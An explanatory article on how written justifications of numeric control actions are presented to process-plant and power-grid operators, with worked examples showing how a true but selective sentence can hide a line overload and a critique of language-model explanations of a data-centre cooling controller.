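# Explaining numeric control actions in words to plant and grid operators

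## What an operator is asked to approve, and why the numbers are hard to judge

Refineries, chemical plants, large cooling systems and power grids run under automatic control. A controller, meaning here any system that computes control actions, reads measurements from the plant and returns settings for its equipment, such as a valve's opening, a furnace's temperature or a generator's power output. It may be a trained neural network, an optimiser that re-solves its equations every minute, or a language model. It usually returns many numbers at once, which together form its action vector. A human operator supervises the controller and often has the power to approve, change or refuse the vector. Engineers and researchers have been trying to give the operator a justification, a text offered as grounds for accepting the action. This text is useful if it helps the operator tell bad actions from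 good ones, but does harm if it only makes the operator more willing to accept both.

### The operator's job

An operator in a process plant watches screens showing temperatures, pressures, flows, tank levels and alarms. Simple control loops hold each quantity at a setpoint. On top of these loops, many plants run advanced process control (APC), software that uses a mathematical model of the unit to move many setpoints together, typically every minute or so. Operators don't approve each move. They consent by leaving the software on, and can object by tightening its limits, taking one valve back into manual control, or switching the software off. In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* (2026), Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at the chemical company Dow, said that when operators face something they cannot explain, "the operator is obligated to turn it off",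 because the operator's job is to keep the plant safe and running. This is one engineer's account, and he cites no regulation for it.

Grid operators work on a larger scale. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) counts about 140 primary and backup transmission control centres in the United States, which take in data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds. Operators' screens show which lines carry current, which generators are running, and the voltage across the network. Some measurements are missing and others contradict one another. For example, a meter may show 58 megawatts on a line whose circuit breakers are open. Software therefore first estimates a consistent state of the grid, usually within a minute, and then computes what would happen if a line or generator failed.

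The operator's own work starts there. According to Choi and colleagues, the operator decides whether a reading is abnormal and why, considers what will happen if it persists, finds the procedure that applies, simulates the options, agrees on one with coworkers, issues the instruction, and checks the result. About 1,000 alarms arrive on an average day. By their estimate, the number can exceed 100,000 in an emergency like the Texas winter storm of 2021.

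Historically, only operators have made control-room decisions, and they still answer for the results. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *eGridGPT*, propose a language-model assistant for grid control rooms but leave the final decision to a person, partly because the assistant "is not legally accountable". American transmission operators must pass a certification examination and work under reliability standards that ran to 1,926 pages in 2023. They must also document and justify the actions they choose. They can therefore use the justification that accompanies a recommendation both to make a decision and to document it, but a text that is good enough for the record may not help them decide.

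### What the controller puts out

On a crude oil distillation unit, one action vector might read: feed down 0.8 per cent, furnace outlet up 1.5 degrees, reflux at the top of the column up 2 per cent, two side draws down a little, and so on for ten or twenty entries. (The figures are invented, the form is not.)

A grid vector mixes different kinds of entry. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) lists the main ones in its simulated grid: raising or lowering a generator's target output within its bounds, capping the production of a wind or solar plant, charging or discharging a storage unit, and changing the topology, which is how lines, loads and generators connect to one another inside substations. Each simulated substation has two conductors, called busbars, and each connection can go to either, so a grid with *k* connections has 2ᵏ possible configurations,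 or more than a million for twenty connections.

Many of the newer controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. At each step the program receives the state *s* of the plant (the measurements, perhaps with a forecast), puts out an action *a*, and receives a reward *r*, a number that its designers have defined: so much for each barrel produced, say, less so much for each degree above a limit. The policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that maps states to actions. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected future reward,

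Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where the average runs over everything that may happen after action *a* in state *s* if the policy chooses all the later actions, and γ, a number a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Q is a single number for the whole vector, so it contains no separate score for the furnace or the reflux. It also covers only what the designers wrote into the reward.

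### Why reading the vector is not enough

The entries in a control vector act jointly. Suppose a power line carries 104 megawatts against a limit of 100. Each extra megawatt from generator A adds 0.1 megawatts to the line, and each extra megawatt from generator B adds 0.5. The controller proposes to raise A by 20 megawatts and lower B by 20. The line would then carry 104 + 0.1 × 20 − 0.5 × 20 = 96 megawatts, which is within the limit. If the operator distrusts the cut at B and approves only the rise at A, the line would carry 106 megawatts, and some other plant would have to absorb 20 megawatts of surplus power. Whether raising A is a good idea therefore depends on what happens at B. Real vectors have many more entries, and the coefficients (here 0.1 and 0.5) change whenever somebody switches a line.

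An operator's memory of what worked on an earlier day is a weak guide to what will work now. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) reports tests of an optimiser on single moments from historic days in European grids, and running the same optimisation at other moments on the same grid gave vastly different results.

Then there is delay. In a distillation column a change at the top can take the better part of an hour to show in the product, by which time the controller has made dozens of further moves. On the grid the delay can run through a whole day. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, treat the switching plan of TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, as 24 linked hourly choices, because the configuration chosen for one hour affects how much switching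 comes later. They score each plan on four quantities, all to be kept low:

- the worst line loading over the day after the loss of any single element (the "N-1" test),
- the largest number of extra busbars in use at any time,
- the number of changes of configuration,
- the number of hours away from the normal configuration.

A plan can improve on one of these only by doing worse on another, so the operator faces a set of trade-offs with no single best plan. An operator who reads only the entry for nine o'clock can tell almost nothing about which trade-offs the plan makes.

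The outcome also depends on a forecast. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger et al., 2023) reports a test in which conditions differed from those the program had planned for. Over 75 per cent of the program's switching actions still relieved congestion compared with doing nothing, but an operator could not have identified the others by looking at the switches involved.

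A good action may also look wrong to operators because it departs from their usual practice. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from TenneT, where operators prefer to keep all busbar couplers, the switches that join the busbars inside a substation, closed all day when feasible. On one day, that plan left the grid overloaded under the N-1 test for a significant number of hours. A plan that reconfigured two substations in the morning removed the overload in all but one time step.

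A plan can also look safer than it is. Groeneveld and colleagues point out that line loadings below 100 per cent, which they compute with a simplified power-flow calculation, rule out only thermal overloads. Voltage, stability and protection equipment need separate checks. The researchers also compared an evolutionary search, a common heuristic, with an exact method on one highly congested day. The search missed plans that needed little switching and had no thermal overloads. Nothing in its output would have shown an operator that these plans were missing.

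### Why the controller chose it, and whether it is good

An operator who asks for an explanation may want to know why the controller chose this action or whether the action is a good one. The first question is about the controller, and the answer is which measurements moved its output and which limit or reward term was decisive. To judge whether the action is good for the plant, the operator needs to compare the result of approving it with the results of the alternatives, taking into account everything the operator is responsible for.

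An explanation of a control action can be true even when the action is a bad one. Dave Strobhar, a human-factors engineer, told Chemical Processing an anecdote from memory about two operators who met equipment failures on the same type of unit. When a belt broke on the fan of an overhead cooler, one operator saw that the APC would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the feed. The operator adjusted the controller's model to hold the feed steady during the repair, and had the unit back to normal within 20 minutes. The other operator's feed was cut, and she could say only that the APC had done it. If the first operator had done nothing and had received the text "feed reduced because overhead temperature is rising towards its limit", the text would have been true. The cut would still have been unnecessary, because a quick repair was available and the controller could act only on what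 it could measure. Such a text would have left the second operator better informed but no better able to object.

A false measurement causes the same problem as a missing one. If a controller receives a false reading of 58 megawatts for a line whose breakers are open, an accurate explanation of its action will include that figure. The reward may also omit something that matters to the operators. In the MapElites tests, one grid's operators required a check that the new configuration would not make a busbar failure worse, while the evaluation of another grid left busbar failures out. The same kind of switching action could therefore pass at one company and fail at the other, even if the explanations of why the optimiser picked it were identical and equally truthful.

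The reverse, a good action with a false reason, is just as possible, and language models have made it easy to produce. Heiko Claussen, chief technologist for AI at the software company AspenTech, told Chemical Processing that a language model asked to explain a controller would be "just making up something". His company sells a competing product, but the concern does not depend on that. An operator who sees through the invented reason might well refuse an action the plant needed.

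If operators must switch off what they cannot explain, as Ashcraft's rule requires, then a text that supplies an explanation removes their reason to do so. This helps when the action was good and the operator was only puzzled, but when the action was bad, even a truthful account of why the controller took it removes a safeguard without replacing it. Ashcraft also worries about operators who carry out a recommendation without asking what is wrong with the unit. A fouled heat exchanger, an instrument beginning to plug and a shift in feed quality can all make a unit underperform, and the same corrective move has different downstream consequences in each case.

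### In control rooms today

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, the TenneT tool, as one of the first AI-based decision tools in a grid control room, and such deployment as still in its infancy. Jan Viebahn of TenneT co-wrote both this paper and the one on the tool, so the assessment is not independent. GridOptions covers nine substations in part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid and supports the security analysis that operators carry out the evening before. It computes line loadings for every configuration in scope with a fast approximation, discards those that overload the grid, and combines the rest into day-long plans under many different weightings of the objectives. It then selects 20 to 30 varied plans and recomputes them with the simulator operators already use. A table shows,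 hour by hour, the worst loading, the number of substations to modify and the number of open couplers.

The operator chooses a plan, or none, and carries it out. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call this mode "AI-assisted full human control". The operator mainly gets a comparison of consequences, which helps in judging whether a plan is good but gives little indication of why the software produced it. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that showing evidence for and against several options, rather than one recommendation to accept or reject, reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance on the tool. This approach does not go as far as having a second system argue against the action. The argument is plausible, but the results that Viebahn and colleagues report do not test it. They report that relatively simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent, but not how often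 operators accepted sound plans or refused unsound ones.

The first version deployed at TenneT computes new loadings each day for a fixed shortlist of plans. The designers judged that a fresh set of plans every day would overload the operators, who need to understand each unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it, and the computation was also slow. The team instead revises the list perhaps once a month, after going through new plans with the operators. This in effect moves the hardest part of the judging out of the evening shift and into a periodic review, something that text written at the moment of decision does not do.

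For process plants, AspenTech sells an adviser called AVA that takes a snapshot of the controller's state, simulates changes to each variable and ranks the results, for example by how close each comes to a target feed of 25,000 barrels a day. Dow has tried it on a couple of applications. Its specialists felt it added little to their existing displays, and Dow has not released it to operators because the cost is high for the value it has delivered so far. ExxonMobil has gone further with AspenTech's control software itself, which it runs with adaptive AI functions to optimise production at 100 wells.

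Most grid work since GridOptions has been research, funding and preparation. The German project *InnOpTEM* found potential savings from optimised switching, but operators would still have to check each result extensively, including for busbar faults and short-circuit currents. The US Department of Energy is funding tools to support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). A European project to build a shared AI model for transmission operators plans its first tests with operators for late 2026 (XYZ.pl, *Sztuczna inteligencja w energetyce. PSE dołączyły do europejskiej inicjatywy AI Grids*). Utilities already use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, but an expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) doubts that most utilities could reconstruct what such a system read, what it did and why.

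Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed operators proposed configurations, asked whether they would switch to them "and if not why", and wrote the answers into the optimiser as constraints. Operators then no longer have to notice those problems during a shift, but the method captures only the objections they could already see and put into words.

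## Choosing the claims an operator can check

A justification short enough to read during a shift can cover only part of an action vector. Whoever designs it has to choose which claims to include, and a claim helps an operator catch a bad action only if the operator can find out whether it is true. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, put this as a general theory: an explanation improves a person's decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI system's advice. Their example is a maze. A program answers that a route to the exit exists. Given only the answer, a person must trust it or solve the maze. Given the route as well, the person can trace it in moments and see whether it crosses a wall. (A faulty route proves little, since another may exist.)

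Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five results where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but in those three, people and the AI also did better together without the explanations. Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, and none of the tasks involved running a plant.

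### Five kinds of claim

The times in this table are rough estimates for an operator who has the right displays open. They are not measurements.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the operator can check it against | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present state | "Line 1 carries 530 MW" | The reading on the display | A few seconds |
| Physical mechanism | "Lowering unit 1 relieves line 1" | Experience for the direction, a model for the size | Seconds for the direction, minutes for the size |
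| Forecast | "The flow will settle at 495 MW" | A separate simulation or a similar past case; later, the plant itself | Minutes before acting, minutes to hours after |
| Limit respected | "Line 2 stays below 300 MW" | The forecast value beside the limit | Seconds for one limit, a full simulation for all of them |
| Comparison with an alternative | "Doing nothing leaves line 1 at 530 MW" | The same figures for the other action | Seconds if the text gives both sets, otherwise another simulation |

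Operators can quickly check a claim about the present state only when the reading is in view. Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, tested a forecasting dashboard with 14 control-room operators, eight from a copper plant and six from a pulp mill. The operators spent a fair amount of time finding and comparing sensors, because they had to locate one, read its value at a certain moment, remember it, and scroll to the next. If a text mentions four sensors on four screens, an operator may therefore spend longer finding them than reading the text. Checking the display also won't reveal a faulty meter if the text repeats that meter's reading.

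An operator can usually judge the direction of a physical mechanism's effect from experience. According to Control Engineering's *Understanding the matrix for APC improvements*, the most lasting feature of a process model is the sign of each gain, meaning whether a quantity rises or falls when a setting goes up. Engineers may retune a control loop many times without changing that sign. The size of the effect is much harder to judge. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) describes a grid controller that measures line flows directly but gets its sensitivities, the megawatts that each generator adds to each line, from a simplified model, an approximation around the current state, or data. The operator cannot read these sensitivities from a meter. Switching a line can even reverse their sign, so signs are less dependable on a grid than in a refinery.

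Operators can also easily mistake an attribution, the score for how much one input contributed to an output, for a mechanism. Zhang and colleagues' dashboard showed these scores for its forecasts, and operators who knew little about AI commonly assumed that an input with a high score was a physical cause. Some were puzzled that the pulp's quality number was an important input for forecasting that same number.

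Forecasts are hard to check before acting on them. *The OAPS solution* (2026) describes a system that recommends control moves to operators of nuclear plants while the output follows changing demand. It displays the past, present and predicted course of key variables, so operators can see whether earlier forecasts came true. This gives them some idea of how reliable the forecasts are, but they can't check the forecast for a new action this way until after they have taken it. In a pulp digester, the vessel where wood chips cook, a change takes several hours to show, according to *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the EXPLAIN Project, the European project behind Zhang and colleagues' study. The project also tried two aids that operators can use before acting: a similar case from the past, and a band around the forecast to show its uncertainty. Old trends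 drawn over current ones could confuse people, and not everyone understood the band. Some operators in Zhang and colleagues' study mistook a display of the forecast's past accuracy for the range in which the process should stay.

An operator can check at a glance that an action respects a single limit by comparing the forecast with the threshold. "All limits are respected" is shorter but much harder to check. In a grid of 500 lines, it covers 500 flows, and under the N-1 test it also covers the flows after the loss of each line, for a total of about 250,000 numbers. Spot checks can refute the claim by finding one violation, but they can't confirm it.

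The usefulness of a comparison depends on the alternative chosen. *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (2026) scores a change in generator output as the highest line loading after the change minus the highest loading without it. It treats small differences as zero because many such changes barely affect the grid. Doing nothing is a natural baseline, but many mediocre actions beat it on an overloaded grid, so it is more useful to compare with an action that a competent colleague would have proposed.

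*Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (Fritz and Bukhsh, 2025) reports that Britain's system operator already publishes such comparisons, in a public dataset that gives the reason for each balancing action and the alternatives it dismissed. The paper's own method instead finds the smallest change in demand that would have led the optimiser to use a particular generator. This explains the optimiser's choice, but an operator could check it only by running the optimiser again. It also doesn't show what would happen on today's grid if the operator used that generator anyway.

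The claims that are quickest to check are the least useful for deciding whether to approve an action. Claims about the present state and the direction of a mechanism can both be correct even when the action is bad, as with the feed cut after the broken fan belt. Claims about limits and comparisons are directly relevant to approval, but checking them requires a trustworthy forecast. A designer can partly solve this problem by printing the numbers for the action, the limit and the alternative side by side, so that the operator only has to compare them. The operator must still trust the simulation that produced the numbers, which should be different from the one the controller used to choose the action.

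### The time budget

Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found an average silent reading rate of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction. At that rate, 60 words take about 15 seconds. Most adults read 175 to 300 words a minute, so the same text takes them 12 to 21 seconds. Older readers and people reading in a second language are slower.

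Those rates are for ordinary reading. Brysbaert also cites an older scheme by the reading researcher Carver, who put reading to learn at 200 words a minute and reading to memorise at 138. At those rates, 60 words would take 18 or 26 seconds. Brysbaert finds no evidence for separate speeds of this kind, apart from the difference between reading and scanning. Still, an operator who has to act on a text is unlikely to read it faster than a novel, and a figure like 495.25 counts as one word but takes longer to read than most words.

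If the text contains five numbers and the operator needs four seconds to find each one on a display, checking adds 20 seconds to the reading time, for a total of 35. At the rate of about 1,000 alarms a day that Choi and colleagues reported, a grid control room receives one every 86 seconds. Reading and checking a single justification would take two fifths of the time between alarms.

This kind of justification would be impractical for every move of a process controller that changes its setpoints each minute. At 60 words a move, an operator would need 15 minutes of every hour just to read them. Justifications of this length suit decisions that come up a few times in a shift, such as a change to the generators' schedule. Operators who choose a plan the evening before, as at TenneT, have minutes to spend on it and can run a simulation themselves.

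### A true sentence that hides an overload

The numbers in the following example are illustrative. Line 1 of a small grid has a limit of 500 megawatts and now carries 530. Line 2 has a limit of 300 and carries 288. The controller proposes to change the output of five generators by

a = (−40, −25, +30, +20, +15) MW.

The changes add up to zero, so total production stays the same. Their sizes are also plausible, since the trained controller in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) picks changes for each generator in steps of 5 megawatts between −50 and +50.

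Multiplying each change by the generator's sensitivity for a line gives its effect on that line.

| Unit | Change (MW) | Sensitivity, line 1 | Effect on line 1 (MW) | Sensitivity, line 2 | Effect on line 2 (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −40 | 0.50 | −20.00 | 0.05 | −2.00 |
| 2 | −25 | 0.30 | −7.50 | 0.10 | −2.50 |
| 3 | +30 | −0.20 | −6.00 | 0.40 | +12.00 |
| 4 | +20 | −0.10 | −2.00 | 0.30 | +6.00 |
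| 5 | +15 | 0.05 | +0.75 | 0.10 | +1.50 |
| Total | 0 | | −34.75 | | +15.00 |

The flow on line 1 falls from 530 to 495.25 megawatts, which is within the line's limit. The flow on line 2 rises from 288 to 303 megawatts, which is 3 megawatts over that line's limit.

Suppose the operator receives the sentence "Units 1 and 2 are lowered to relieve line 1". The operator could confirm every word in a few seconds and approve the action, even though it overloads another line. The sentence is true because line 1 is over its limit, both units are lowered, and lowering them reduces the flow on line 1. It would also score well for completeness, since the two units account for 27.5 of the 34.75 megawatts of relief, or 79 per cent.

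The sentence is also misleading about line 2. Units 1 and 2 lower the flow there by 4.5 megawatts, so an operator who considered only those units would expect the flow to fall. The overload comes from units 3 and 4, which the sentence omits. Line 2 had 12 megawatts to spare, and unit 3 alone adds 12. An operator might well tolerate 3 megawatts over the limit for a short time, but has to know about the overload to make that decision.

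A better action was available, in which unit 5 takes over 15 megawatts of the rise planned for unit 3. The vector becomes (−40, −25, +15, +20, +30). Line 1 then carries 499 megawatts and line 2 carries 298.5, both within their limits. The sentence about units 1 and 2 is true of both plans, so it cannot help an operator tell them apart.

Even the figure for line 1 is somewhat uncertain. The line needs 30 megawatts of relief and should get 34.75. If the sensitivities overstate the effect by a sixth, the real relief is just under 30 and line 1 stays over its limit too.

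### Three ways to shorten the vector

Operators had trouble with long tables of numbers well before anyone used language models to explain them. *The MPC elucidator* (Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues, 2002) analysed the work of operators who supervised predictive controllers through displays built on such tables, and described a decision-support system designed for them. A written justification has even less room than a display. It can list the largest effects first, group table entries into physical patterns, or report only outcomes and margins.

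The sentence about units 1 and 2 came from listing the largest effects first. What such a list includes depends on which effects the designer ranks. If the designer ranks them by their effect on line 1, the line that prompted the action, units 1 and 2 come first and line 2 never appears. If the designer ranks them by the size of the change, units 1 and 3 come first, but the text still doesn't mention line 2. Ranking effects on all lines together would put unit 3's 12 megawatts on line 2 in second place, and an operator who knew that line 2 had only 12 to spare might notice the problem. This works because the example is small. In a vector with fifty entries, forty effects of half a megawatt each can overload a line without any of them reaching the top of the list.

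Ranking causes by size can also mislead. Fritz and Bukhsh describe a toy network in which the cheapest of five generators runs at only 234 of its 500 megawatts while four lines are full. The usual way to rank full lines is by shadow price, the saving in total cost from one more megawatt of capacity. One line had the highest shadow price, at 53.2 dollars, so a text that put the largest item first would have given that line as the cause. They then computed the smallest change in demand that would raise the cheapest generator's output to 400 megawatts. The change was an increase of 50 megawatts at one point in the network, and it relieved a different line.

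Grouping replaces separate entries with a pattern that operators already have a name for, such as more throughput in a column or a shift of production from one region to another. If units 1 and 2 are in the west and the others in the east, the whole vector becomes "shift 65 MW of production from west to east". This phrase covers all five units, but it omits how the increase is split among the eastern units, and in this example whether the plan works depends on that split. With all 65 MW on unit 3, line 2 would carry 309.5 MW. With all of it on unit 5, line 2 would carry 290 MW, but line 1 would stay overloaded at 505.75 MW. The controller's plan and the better plan both shift 65 MW from west to east, so the operator would read the same description for either.

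Reporting outcomes and margins would have exposed the problem: "Line 1: 530 to 495, limit 500. Line 2: 288 to 303, limit 300." But this report doesn't show which generators cause the overload, so the operator can't tell from it what to change. Shortening it further can also hide the overload itself. The highest line loading falls from 106 to 101 per cent, so a report with only that number would correctly present the action as an improvement over doing nothing. It would not show that the overload has moved to a line that was within its limit before. A report on only the lines overloaded at the start would leave out line 2 altogether.

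Of the three, outcomes and margins are the best place to start, as long as the designer selects the lines that will be closest to their limits after the action. The text can then use its remaining words for the entries that matter most to those lines, and for one alternative:

"Line 1 carries 530 MW, over its limit of 500. Lowering units 1 and 2 by 65 MW and raising units 3, 4 and 5 by the same amount brings it to 495 but raises line 2 from 288 to 303, over its limit of 300. Moving 15 MW of the generation increase from unit 3 to unit 5 brings line 1 to 499 and line 2 to 298.5."

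This is 58 words long and takes about 15 seconds to read. The hard part is getting a system to write it. A controller that had found the better plan would presumably have proposed it, so the third and fourth sentences have to come from a separate calculation or from a second system assigned to argue against the controller's plan.

### The Hewlett Packard Enterprise cooling example

In *LC-Opt* (2025), Naug, Guillen and colleagues at Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Oak Ridge National Laboratory trained controllers on a simulation of the liquid cooling system of Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer. A language model then explained the controllers' actions, and people who knew the field judged whether each explanation fitted the measurements and the action, covered all relevant parts of the action, and was factually correct. Naug and colleagues call the first criterion faithfulness, but an explanation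 can fit the numbers without giving the reasons that produced the action.

In the main example, the controller received measurements of the temperature of three groups of servers and the heat entering each. It output five values: coolant shares of 0.24, 0.35 and 0.41 for the three branches, a supply temperature of 40.95, and a pump flow of 24.66. According to the language model's text, temperatures were tolerable, so the controller had raised the supply temperature to save energy, and branch 3 received the most coolant because the controller was "targeting demand". The expert accepted the explanation of the supply temperature but noted that the text "does not completely explain the other values". The text also does not explain why the coolant was divided this way, or mention the pump flow or the first two branches' shares.

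The expert's comment is too mild. Branch 3 was the coolest and took in the least heat, about 31,600 against 46,800 for each of the others. It got the most coolant although its demand was the lowest, so the reason given in the text contradicts the measurements. An operator who had the six numbers could have noticed this in seconds. The remark about tolerable temperatures is also doubtful. If the measurements are in kelvin, they convert to 42.3, 40.9 and 38.1 degrees Celsius, and the ideal range in Naug and colleagues' performance tests ends at 40.

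Twenty of the text's 54 words are about environmental compliance, uptime and the social benefits of saving energy, which an operator cannot check against anything in the control room. Reading them takes about five of the roughly thirteen seconds needed for the whole text.

The text of a second example describes branch 2 as relatively cool, which lets the controller move cooling towards hotter or busier branches. But in the action, branch 2 receives 61 per cent of the coolant, and it also had the most heat coming in. Unless its share had been even higher a moment earlier, the text has the direction backwards for the largest entry in the vector. This fault is worse than the one in the first example, yet the expert reviewed the second more favourably, calling it "one of the better examples" because it covered all three branches.

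Naug and colleagues acknowledge that in certain cases the texts explain at most one valve, the one on the branch with the highest heat input. In effect, these texts are shortened by putting the largest item first, though nobody designed them that way. Two other cases, in Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *LLM Explanation and Guidance Evaluation*, conflict with each other. In one, the controller set a very low pump pressure, −2.185 on a scale that allows negative numbers. The text called this highly aggressive cooling and recommended raising the pressure to save energy. In the other, the pressure was very high, at 1.869, and the text also called it highly aggressive but recommended lowering it. If more pressure drives more coolant through the servers, the two texts cannot both be right. The expert endorsed both recommendations, although an operator can check the sign in a few seconds.

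## Extracting reasons from the controller

A trained network returns an action without reasons. Anyone who wants to write a justification, or have a language model write one, must first compute the reasons. Researchers do this in three main ways. Attribution scores each measurement by how much it moved the action. Expected-outcome methods estimate the gains expected from the action and when they will occur. Counterfactual methods change the state or the action and compare the results.

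*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts all three behind one language-model interface and tests them on a simulated process with four water tanks. Two upper tanks drain by gravity into two lower ones, and a controller sets the voltages of two pumps to hold the lower tanks at chosen levels. Each pump's water reaches more than one tank, so the controller cannot correct one level without disturbing the other. Sometimes a level moves away from its new setpoint before moving towards it, which engineers call an inverse response. An operator who saw this could easily suspect that a sound action was a mistake.

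Every 20 seconds the controller reads six numbers, namely the four levels and the error in each lower tank, and returns two voltages between 0.1 and 10. Kim and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

r = −(100e₁² + 100e₂² + d²),

where e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the two lower tanks and d is the size of the change in the pump voltages since the last step, all on normalised scales.

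### Attribution

The usual attributions are Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. For a controller with n inputs and one output, the value of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and j) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The term f(S) is the controller's average output when the inputs in S have their present values and the others take values from a reference set, such as a sample of ordinary states. In effect, the formula switches the inputs to their present values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that input j makes when its turn comes.

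Suppose a controller sets a cooling valve from two inputs, temperature and feed rate. (The numbers are invented.)

| Inputs at their present values | Valve opening |
|---|---|
| Neither | 40% |
| Temperature only | 50% |
| Feed rate only | 44% |
| Both | 60% |

Temperature adds 10 points if it is counted first and 16 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is the average, 13. The feed rate adds 4 points if counted first and 10 if counted second, so its value is 7. The two values add up to the 20-point difference between the usual opening and the present one.

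If the temperature returned to normal while the feed rate stayed high, the valve would close by 16 points, though an operator who reads "temperature contributed 13 points" may expect 13. Six of the 20 points arise only when both inputs are high. The formula splits these evenly between the inputs, so temperature is credited with three, but all six would disappear. The scores also depend on the reference set. If the reference states were all as hot as the present one, temperature would score zero for the same valve opening.

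Each output needs its own score for every input, so a controller with n inputs and m outputs has n × m scores. The four-tank controller, with six inputs and two outputs, has 12. A grid controller with 500 measurements and 50 outputs would have 25,000, far more than the 50 action values they are meant to explain.

Kim and colleagues compute the scores with DeepSHAP, a fast approximation for neural networks. When they asked which variable mattered most 4,020 seconds into a run, the system identified one for each pump: the error in tank 2 for pump 1, with a score of +5.8, and the error in tank 1 for pump 2, with −1.35. This is informative because an operator might well assume that pump 1 controls tank 1. Kim and colleagues found a mistake in their attribution code after making the paper's main figure, so these are the corrected scores. They say the correction does not affect their conclusions,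 but an operator given only the explanation in words could not have noticed the mistake.

Another way to reduce the number of scores is to add them up. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained a controller for the compressed-air supply of a tool factory. Its largest version takes nine inputs (the air pressure, five forecasts of demand over the next 25 seconds, and the state of each compressor) and sets three compressors. A full attribution would have 27 scores, but the paper sums them over the compressors and reports nine. These show how strongly each input pushed total output up or down, but not which compressor it affected. If high pressure lowered one compressor's load by 0.3 and raised another's by 0.3, its total score would be zero. The scores can be added only because all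 three outputs are loads on a common scale.

Pressure had the highest score in every version of the trained controller, usually followed by the nearest demand forecast. Bezold and colleagues checked this ranking against gradients, which measure how far the output moves for a tiny change in each input. The two methods mostly agreed, but in the version with three compressors and three forecasts, the state of the first compressor ranked above the nearest forecast by Shapley values and below it by gradients. An explanation listing the two main causes would therefore have included a different second cause depending on the method.

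They also scored a controller that had gone through only five rounds of training, and the state of the first compressor scored highest. Bezold and colleagues conclude that attributions mean little until a controller is competent. But the scores may have described this poor controller correctly, and an engineer who knew that pressure should dominate could have rejected it on that evidence. This check works on a whole policy before anyone uses it, but it helps much less with a single bad action from a good controller. In the five-generator example, line 1 could have had by far the highest score, as expected, and the action would still have been bad.

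Bezold and colleagues report an energy saving of about 4 per cent on one representative day, using the factory's recorded demand. They report no test with operators.

Some researchers instead fit a simpler model to the network and read the contributions from that. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, did so for a network that steers a simulated ship to its berth in Trondheim harbour. The network reads nine inputs, including the distance to the berth, the ship's speed and the nearest obstacle, and returns five commands: the force of three thrusters and the angle of two of them. A linear model tree sorts the present state by a series of yes-or-no tests on single inputs. At the end of each branch is a linear formula for each command,

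command = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉ + constant,

so the contribution of each input can be read from its weight and value. The tree runs beside the network in real time and gives 9 × 5 = 45 contributions at every moment.

Strictly, these contributions explain the tree and not the network. An earlier paper from the same project, *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022), reports that the trees do not copy the network optimally but perform closely enough. Similar performance is weak evidence that the tree's reasons match the network's, because two controllers can bring a ship to the same berth with different thruster commands.

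Either method shows the operator what the controller was reacting to. This is most useful when a meter is in doubt. If the false reading of 58 megawatts on a line with open breakers had a high score, the operator would have grounds to distrust the action. But an attribution doesn't show what the action will do to the plant.

### Expected outcomes

To find out what the controller expects to gain, a designer can split its expected future reward by objective and by time:

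Q(s, a) = E[ Σₖ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ,ₖ ],

where k runs over the objectives, t runs over the time steps, and rₜ,ₖ is the part of the reward that objective k brings at step t. The single number Q becomes a table with a row for each objective and a column for each step. The four-tank process has three objectives: the level in tank 1, the level in tank 2, and small changes in the pump voltages.

To fill in the table, Kim and colleagues have a language model rewrite the reward function so that it returns the three parts separately. They then run the controller forward in a simulator and record each part at each step. In the result for 4,000 seconds, the controller worked on tank 2 first and then reduced both errors together. Tank 1 showed an inverse response at about the same time. An operator who saw tank 1's level move the wrong way could learn from this explanation that the controller was prioritizing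 tank 2.

The same explanation could also persuade an operator to wait while a bad action caused damage. To tell a good action from a bad one, the operator needs a prediction that could prove wrong, such as the lowest level tank 1 should reach and the time by which the level should start rising again. The simulation produces both numbers, but the language model's answer included neither.

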